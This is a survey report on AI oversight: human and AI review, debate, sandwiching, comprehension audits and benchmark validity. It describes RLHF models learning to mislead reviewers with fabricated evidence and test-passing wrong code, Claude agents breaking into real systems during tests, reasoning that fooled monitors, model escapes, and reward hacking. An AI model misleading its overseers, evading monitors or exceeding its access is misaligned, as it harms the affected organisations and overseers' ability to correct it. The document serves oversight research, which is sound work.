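A minimum standard is still useful. Before the 2009 study, two of the eight hospitals never completed all six basic steps for any patient, and neither hospital needed a new medical discovery to fix this. A checklist gives a junior employee grounds to ask why nobody has done a test. Once signed, it also gives investigators a statement to compare with what happened.

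Outsiders can use a common checklist to compare developers, since each has to answer the same questions. Narrower checklists, such as AEF-1 for outside evaluators or the validity checklist from a review of 445 AI benchmarks, serve a similar purpose. But comparison works only if the answers vary and someone verifies them. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100%, which gave patients almost no help in choosing between them.

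Any team can answer yes to a checklist item such as "Did the team consider the risk of misuse?" An item that requires the date of a misuse test, the model version, the number of attempts and the raw results is harder to tick without doing the work, and those details let an outsider repeat part of the test.

### Evidence that a checklist reduces harm

Completed forms and certificates can't show that an AI checklist reduces harm. A convincing study would need a comparison group, which researchers could create by randomizing when each development team adopts the checklist. They would also have to observe for themselves whether teams carried out the steps, and measure outcomes the checklist doesn't mention, because teams could otherwise improve their scores by focusing only on the listed items.

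Serious accidents are too rare to be the main outcome. Ontario's 215,000 operations were too few to confirm a 9% fall in deaths, so a handful of AI developers releasing a few models a year would have no chance of showing a fall in disasters. Researchers could count less serious faults instead. Bodkin and colleagues describe proposals to record how many defects review misses and how long each takes to find, grouped by severity. They also describe proposals to instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see whether the usual oversight catches the sabotage.

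Researchers could also plant two sets of faults, one that the checklist covers and one that it doesn't. A useful checklist should raise the detection rate for the first set. If the detection rate for the second set also fell, the checklist would be drawing attention away from the faults it leaves out, and the developer could end up less safe even though its record had improved.

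## How well do people review work they could not do themselves?

People who accept or reject AI work don't need to be able to produce it themselves, as long as they can spot its faults. But developers also train models on reviewers' approval, which can make faults harder to see without making them rarer.

### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A reviewer then had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, too little time to read the whole passage. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a hard coding problem, and a reviewer had ten minutes to judge it and could run the program on test cases. The 35 reading reviewers were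 mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the ten programming reviewers were students who knew Python well. All reviewers earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers then trained the models on stand-ins for human approval. One reading model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because reviewers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

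| | Reading (judgements of arguments) | Reading (general preferences) | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Miss rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training, but reviewers approved more of them. In one of the reading experiments, the reviewers did worse than chance. The programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

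The trained reading models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers, whereas the earlier version's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

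These models were small and much weaker than today's, and the reviewers were rushed, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how well an expert with ample time would review a current model's work. Later research has used stronger models and mostly studied one possible remedy, giving the reviewer help from another AI.

### When AI helps the reviewer

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.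 Using the people's majority verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences. Only one clearly raised accuracy. It showed raters the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did no harm. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but automation bias cancelled out the benefit by making them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

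When the human raters were given only evidence as help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the researchers collected these ratings later from the same pool of people. In an even later round, unassisted raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped in that round, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than no help.

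*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. In the main comparison, 420 people worked without AI help from the researchers. Their majority vote was right on 49.9% of questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9%. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant gain over GPT-5-mini alone.

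A separate group of 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers compared their results with those of the unassisted group on 122 questions where the model was unsure. Where the model's main answer was right, the help raised accuracy by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance, and people adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap (5.8 to 29.0 points, and −2.2 to 12.7), so this study alone doesn't establish that the gains differ. But Jain and colleagues saw an even sharper contrast when they showed people the AI's reasoning and verdict.

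This pattern matters because overseers are needed mainly when the AI is wrong. Suppose the same gains applied to 1,000 questions, 900 of which the AI answered correctly. People would give about 157 more correct answers where the AI was right and about 5 more where it was wrong. Overall accuracy would rise by 16 percentage points, and an organisation that tracked only this figure would think its oversight had greatly improved, even though its reviewers would be correcting hardly any more of the AI's mistakes.

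AI help can also divert reviewers from what they are supposed to check. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller tasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split this conversation into ten tasks about gardening, none of which involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method gave the wrong final answer to every deception question in the test set, though there were only a few.

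The model's confidence was also about the same for its wrong answers about deception as for its right ones, so a rule that sends people the cases where the AI is unsure would not single out its mistakes. The people in this study weren't experts. Experts might have made better use of the help, but they would still need some way to know which answers to doubt.

### More work than reviewers can read

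Even a good reviewer can read only a limited amount of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

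The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of changes had tripled, people commented on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes had no human review.

Reviewers weren't especially careless with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found that they wrote slightly more comments on it than on comparable changes and took about 20% longer to approve it, which suggests that they were short of time. Developers also didn't have to reverse a larger share of the AI-written changes later. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can reverse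 the change that caused it, and they are less likely to notice one in code that nobody has read.

This was one company with unusually generous AI budgets, but reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. In the public projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. Human review was thinnest there for 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of such accounts' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30% overall and to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

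One response is to have people make a few important decisions instead of reading everything. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out complete social science studies. When the agents ran every stage, 72% of the studies had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion that didn't match the results. The rate fell to 16% when people had to approve the research question, the method and the final publication, and fixed code handled the data and statistics. A smaller follow-up suggested that the human decisions and the fixed code each helped. But the people making these decisions had to be able to judge a research design, and even then 35% of the studies failed the test for credible causal claims.

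### Checking whether anyone understands the work

If people approve more work than they read, a developer needs a way to check whether anyone still understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to do this for AI research. Auditors embedded in the company would select pieces of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They would choose some at random and others because the work was important or the review looked weak.

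The auditors would study the code, results and decision records before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes at short notice so nobody had time to cram. The team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions, and would have to say if they had learned something only after finishing the work. They could divide the knowledge among themselves, as long as at least one of them understood each important part.

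The team must thoroughly understand the system's design, how its code behaves and how they made the main research decisions. For the findings and the analysis of results, they need only know the material well and show that they took proper care, and they don't have to explain the model's internal workings. This lower standard for results seems risky. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra presented its own faulty setup as a finding, and a reviewer could see the mistake only by understanding how the model had produced the result.

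A team could pass, pass on condition that it closes a gap by a deadline, or fail. If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on its work, even for internal use, until the team had closed the gaps in its knowledge. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal to a review board, and nobody would be disciplined for a poor answer.

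Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding from a fairly small sample. If a share p of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. These figures assume that auditors never pass work that should fail. If they missed half of it, the first case would take 35 audits instead of 17.

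Auditors who depend on a developer for money or access have a reason to be lenient, and developers in a race have a reason to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues propose outside auditors whom the developer doesn't choose, and ultimately a legal requirement. They also recognize that engineers could become scapegoats for systems they can't control, which is one reason for the ban on discipline. Another objection is that AI could review AI's work well enough to make human understanding unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet shown this to be safe.

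No leading AI developer has tried these audits, and a team that explains its work well might still overlook a flaw in it. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The prospect of an audit might therefore improve reviews even if the audit found little. A pilot could plant errors in the work and measure whether teams that pass their audits find more of them.

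### Anthropic's search of its own records

Some records are too large for people to read. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet, but a configuration error had left some tests connected. The review found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

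The AI agents Anthropic used for this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

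Spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would take a person about 77 working years, so only AI could have reviewed them all. The search found the four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that there are no others. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

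An AI reviewer can also be too quick to accept the reasoning of the model it is reviewing. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

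Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake. In July they wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September they had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. This resembles what Wen and colleagues saw in much smaller models, although Anthropic found no sign that Claude's training directly encouraged the biased reasoning.

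Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize the systems as real when they saw each of the systems' responses without the reasoning that came before it. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that people judged best when they saw the evidence without the AI's conclusions. Human and AI reviewers would probably judge an agent's work better if they looked at what it did and what happened before reading its explanation.

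That still wouldn't show how many incidents a search misses. Rechecking a random sample of discarded transcripts would hardly help, because serious incidents are rare. Even if the first stage had wrongly discarded 1,000 of them, a sample of 10,000 discarded transcripts would have only about a 2% chance of containing one. Anthropic would learn more by planting transcripts of invented incidents and counting how many the search finds. The invented incidents would need to vary enough that they don't all resemble the four it already knows about.

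## How is the gap between overseers and AI systems measured?

Planted errors show how often a reviewer misses faults that people already know how to make. Testing whether an oversight method would still work on a much stronger model is harder, because that model may not exist yet, and if it did, people might be unable to grade its work. Researchers therefore create the gap themselves by choosing a task with known answers and handicapping the overseer, who might lack expertise, have too little time, be unable to see a key document, or be a smaller AI model. They keep the answers hidden until the end, then measure how much of the lost accuracy the method recovers.

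### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

Cotra proposed one version of this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model is sandwiched between ordinary people, who are less capable than it is at the task, and experts, who are more capable. One of Cotra's examples is getting sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. People with no medical training question the model, compare its answers or retrain it, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Once they are convinced that its advice is reliable, clinicians grade it. If the advice is bad, the researchers revise the method and try again. They want a method that works the first time, because nobody will be able to grade the advice of a model that surpasses every expert.

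In 2022 Anthropic ran a simplified version of this experiment. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and from QuALITY, a reading test. Anthropic used answer keys in place of expert graders. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

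| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. But the results cover only four people per task, because Anthropic left out one person from each group who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't. On 84 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, but was right only 81% of the time. In the full design, non-experts have to decide for themselves when the model is reliable enough, and a group this overconfident would probably stop too early.

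### Performance gap recovered

Researchers often sum up such a result with a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (assisted score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

The weak score is what the overseer achieves without the method. The ceiling is what experts, or a strong model trained on correct answers, would achieve. If the weak score is 60, the ceiling is 80 and the method raises the score to 72, it has recovered 12 of the 20 missing points, or 60%.

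By this measure, Anthropic's participants recovered 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY when the weak score is that of people working alone. If the best model-only score is used instead, the figures fall to 40% and 37%. The second comparison matters more for oversight because it shows how much people added to what the model could do by itself. The result also depends on the ceiling, which for MMLU was 90%, an unmeasured estimate of what a committee of experts might score. If the true figure were 85%, participants with the same scores would have recovered 65% of the gap instead of 55%.

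A method can recover a large share of the gap and still leave many errors. In the worked example, 28% of the answers are wrong, and recovering the whole gap would still leave 20% wrong.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to software by testing whether non-experts could get a model to write professional requirements for a website. The system splits the job into a tree of small decisions. For each one, users mostly choose between options or rank them, but can also say they don't know or don't care. Their answers shape the later questions. The score is the share of the intended website's requirements that the finished document covers.

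With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average score rose from 0.359 after an ordinary chat to 0.554 with the method, which Zhou and colleagues report as a 54% gain. If a perfect document scores 1, the method closed 30% of the gap between the chat score and a perfect score. But Google's coding tool scored 0.464 without asking the user anything, and the method closed only 17% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it closed 5% of the gap left by Anthropic's coding tool.

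The main scores also come from simulated users and an AI judge. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated users against real ones, but each simulated user's instructions fully described the intended website, whereas real novices often don't know what they want until they see it.

### When a weak model teaches a strong one

Other experiments replace the human overseer with a small model. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker models, which contained many mistakes. The strong models typically became more accurate than the weaker models, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation. With the best training method, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. One explanation is that the strong model already has most of the skill it needs, and the labels mainly indicate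 which task to do.

This doesn't always work. Burns and colleagues warned that a strong model can copy its teacher's errors if those errors are easy to learn. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) adds that a teacher can pass on bad aims.

By 2026 AI agents were doing this research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods. They used a small open model to teach a larger one and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research is already practical.

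The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The nine copies of Claude could also try an idea, see its score on an evaluation server and try another. A method found this way may work for little beyond the pair of models and the dataset it was tested on. A developer supervising a model whose work nobody can grade would have no such server, so they couldn't search for a method this way.

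### Debate with a weaker judge

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people made many of their errors in an early consultancy experiment because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In another experiment, described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

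Debate has helped most when the judge lacked information that the debaters had. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better than under consultancy. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story too. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly when debaters had no extra information. Some of the earlier benefit therefore came from finding the right passage rather than from better checking. An overseer of a very capable model may have all the work in front of them and still be unable to follow it.

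*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to that situation. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see both the problem and the solution judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings, adding the critic made the judge more accurate than consultancy did and cut its miss rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. Consultants in this study defended their own answers, so the comparison didn't handicap consultancy by forcing a model to argue for something false.

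The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking after reading the critic's view. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit in any pairing, so most of the benefit came from one independent critique. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge, which is sensible but requires a task with known answers. They also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

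*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) is the newest large study with human judges. In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing the case. The share of judges who chose the correct statement out of two rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

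Debate's gain looks large partly because its judges started below the 50% that guessing would give. Judging by the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, a difference that chance could easily produce. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was informative but far from safe to rely on, since people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time.

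Results were mixed when AI judges read the same kind of debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after giving some of the judges false beliefs about the topic. The truth had no advantage in panels of seven copies of one model, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6%. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones (11.1% versus 27.8%).

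A judge's verdicts can also be used to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how it is scored. That evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which compares debate with ordinary training on AI feedback. However, Carro and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

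### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Most of these experiments test a few particular gaps. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to describe how oversight fares as the gap grows, using the Elo ratings that rank chess players. If the overseer has rating G and the model trying to get past it has rating H, then:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

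Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. In a given game, a 100-point rise in general rating might add 80 points to a model's overseer rating but only 20 to its opponent rating. These amounts vary by game, so the effect of a 400-point gap in general rating does too.

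| Game | The overseer's task | Success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure, 51.7%, but a judge who flipped a coin would score 50%. Random players would almost never win the other three games, so 13.5% in Mafia may reflect more skill. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US requirement that a nuclear reactor have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

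The percentages in the table allow for overseeing in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Two steps with a 70% chance each have a 49% chance overall, so splitting the gap helps only if a single large step would have had a lower chance. Splitting tends to help where general ability adds more to a model's skill as an overseer than as an opponent. The percentages assume the number of steps that Engels and colleagues calculated to be best for each game.

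These success rates are projections from lines fitted to the results. In the actual games of Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their hidden flaws worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Chatbot Arena partly measures what users like rather than ability. The study is more useful for showing that oversight weakens at different rates on different tasks than for predicting how often it will fail.

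### Differences an overseer can't perceive

All these measurements need a person or an answer key that can tell right from wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) works out what follows when the evaluator can't. The theory partitions everything an evaluator might see into groups of items that the evaluator can't tell apart. An evaluator's verdict can depend only on an item's group, so it can't reflect a difference that the evaluator doesn't perceive.

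Suppose a reviewer reads three proofs. One is sound, one has an obvious error, and one has a subtle error that the reviewer can't detect. The reviewer can't tell the sound proof from the subtly flawed one, so has to pass both or fail both. A hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help. A second reviewer helps only by telling apart a pair that the first can't, which even a worse reviewer overall could do. This may partly explain why discussion helped Carro and colleagues' mixed panels of seven but not the uniform ones.

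The theory also explains why passing a test and failing it don't carry the same weight. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to answer both the same way, so a test that includes both will expose it if they need different answers. But a model can also ignore distinctions that its evaluator can't draw, and answer exactly as a weaker model would. A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least the distinctions the evaluator draws, but it puts no upper limit on what the model can do. Harder questions don't change this if the same evaluator grades the answers. Mahran concludes that behaviour alone can't show that a model lacks an ability unless we assume that the model is cooperating.

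The proof shows only that perfect imitation is possible in principle. A real model would have to predict how the weaker model behaves and reproduce that behavior, and it might make mistakes. Telling inputs apart also doesn't imply competence, since a program that just repeats its input distinguishes every input without understanding any of them.

Still, the theory points to a weakness in performance gap recovered. If the experts who set the ceiling overlook a flaw, a method that overlooks the same flaw can recover 100% of the measured gap. The score leaves out flaws the experts couldn't see, which may be the most important ones with very capable models.

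### Which signs of decline go untracked

Oversight can also get worse as the models themselves change. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) studied this through a literature review, the institute's own analysis and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. It found that current methods depend on properties of today's systems that further development is likely to erode. For example, many models reason in readable text before they act, so a monitor can read their plans.

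The institute's summary, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes existing methods as working largely well for current systems. But it lists more than twenty ways they could degrade, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties aren't routinely tracked. Taylor gives three examples of properties that need continued measurement:

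- How much a model can work out in a single pass through its network, before it writes anything down. The more it can do this way, the less its written reasoning has to reveal.
- Whether a model's internal concepts shift as training continues. A tool built to read the old concepts might stop working without any obvious sign.
- How well a model can get past the monitors that watch it.

Ordinary benchmark scores and incident logs could miss all three. A monitor might raise fewer alarms each month because the model is behaving better or because the monitor is becoming less able to catch bad behavior, and the log would look the same in either case. Developers could learn more by repeating the same tests on every new model. They could give the model problems to solve without writing out its reasoning, try last year's monitoring tools on it, and instruct it to evade the current monitor.

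The institute also recommends that developers name the properties their safety claims rely on and forecast how long those properties will last. Its own forecasts rest partly on expert opinion, which has a mixed record on AI. The interviewees disagreed about some central questions, including whether models will stop reasoning in text. The finding that developers don't routinely track many of these properties is easier to trust, because it concerns the present and outsiders could check it by asking for the measurements.

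### Whether artificial gaps predict real ones

Few studies have directly tested whether these results carry over to real gaps, and the available evidence is discouraging. Debate's advantage shrank when researchers replaced a judge who lacks a document with one who has all the information but may not understand it. Human and AI judges also responded differently to similar debates, so results from small models may not predict how people will do. The clearest warning comes from Anthropic's method, which recovered 97% of the gap in the experiment but, according to The Decoder, failed to help in production.

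Artificial gaps can also make oversight look worse than it would be in practice. A participant given five minutes to check a story could have an hour in real life, with a search engine and colleagues to ask. Consultants who must defend a wrong answer half the time probably give less helpful advice than most real AI systems. But a model that deceives on instruction during one short game is easier to study than one that chooses when to deceive. These errors bias results in opposite directions, and no one knows how far they cancel out.

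Researchers could test whether a method's results on small gaps predict its results on wider ones. They would measure the method on several small gaps, forecast how much of a wider gap it will recover, and record the forecast before anyone sees the answers. The answers would have to come from outside the experiment, such as from hidden test cases for a program or an unfinished laboratory study. If forecasts failed on gaps that researchers can still check, there would be little reason to trust them on wider ones. Accurate forecasts would justify some confidence in the method, but only for work whose answers eventually become known.

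## What makes a test result trustworthy evidence?

When the right answers are known in advance, a fixed rule can score a model's work, and nobody has to follow how the model produced it. The score can still mislead. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 medical exam questions correctly, and a hospital wants to let patients ask it for advice. Before relying on the score, the hospital would need to check four things:

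- Validity is whether exam questions measure the ability to advise patients.
- Reliability is whether the model would get about the same score if someone ran and graded the test again.
- Sampling is whether there are enough questions, and whether they resemble the ones patients ask.
- Elicitation is the effort testers made to draw out the model's best performance.

Meeting one of these requirements does not help meet the others. A longer exam, for example, would make the score more precise but no more relevant to patients.

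### From a score to a claim

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency that its makers say it measures. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on the claim drawn from the result as well as on the test. A model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably solve textbook linear algebra problems too, because the two draw on similar techniques. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model can reason about mathematics as well as a human expert. The wider the gap between what testers measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. This matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk.

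Some of that evidence can come from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of several benchmarks that are all meant to measure mathematical reasoning. If they do, models that score well on one should tend to score well on the rest (convergent validity). The scores should also correlate less with scores for other abilities (discriminant validity). The second check matters for language models because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two mathematics tests could correlate even if neither test measures anything specific to mathematics.

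### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well published benchmarks support the claims made with them. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened the 2,189 matches and kept 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and what its creators concluded.

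| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those with one) | 47.8% |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Creators give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Creators use statistical tests or report uncertainty | 16.0% |

Some faults that affect scores are easy to overlook. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, so a model could solve a problem and still be marked wrong for the format of its answer. Others used questions from convenient sources. The AIME, for example, is an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers, with which language models make more errors.

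Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define what they want to measure, test unrelated skills, such as formatting, separately, and choose questions that represent the whole task. Creators who reuse old questions should say so and consider whether models saw them in training. They should also report statistical uncertainty, study the errors models make, and explain why the test supports their claim. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) illustrates the last point with medical exams. A high score can lead people to claim that a model has a doctor's expertise, but passing exams is a small part of what doctors do.

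The review's percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.524. The percentages are especially uncertain where they depend on judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. The papers also come from academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the review can't show how common these faults are in the tests that developers run before releasing a model.

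### How much a score could change by chance

Even a valid test gives a slightly different score with a different set of questions. If a model passes a share p of n independent questions, the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model scores 80% on 200 questions, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 points, either way, so the score is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

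If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 84% on a different 200, the second isn't clearly better, because the margin of error on the four-point difference is about 7.5 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce that margin. If the second model got ten questions right that the first got wrong, and the reverse happened on only two, the difference would still be four points but the margin would shrink to about 3.3, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

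Running the same questions again tests reliability, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers each time. It adds much less information about how the model would do on new questions. Six runs on each of 200 questions would produce 1,200 results, and treating them all as independent would give a margin of error of 2.3 points. If the model always gave the same answers, the correct margin would still be 5.5 points.

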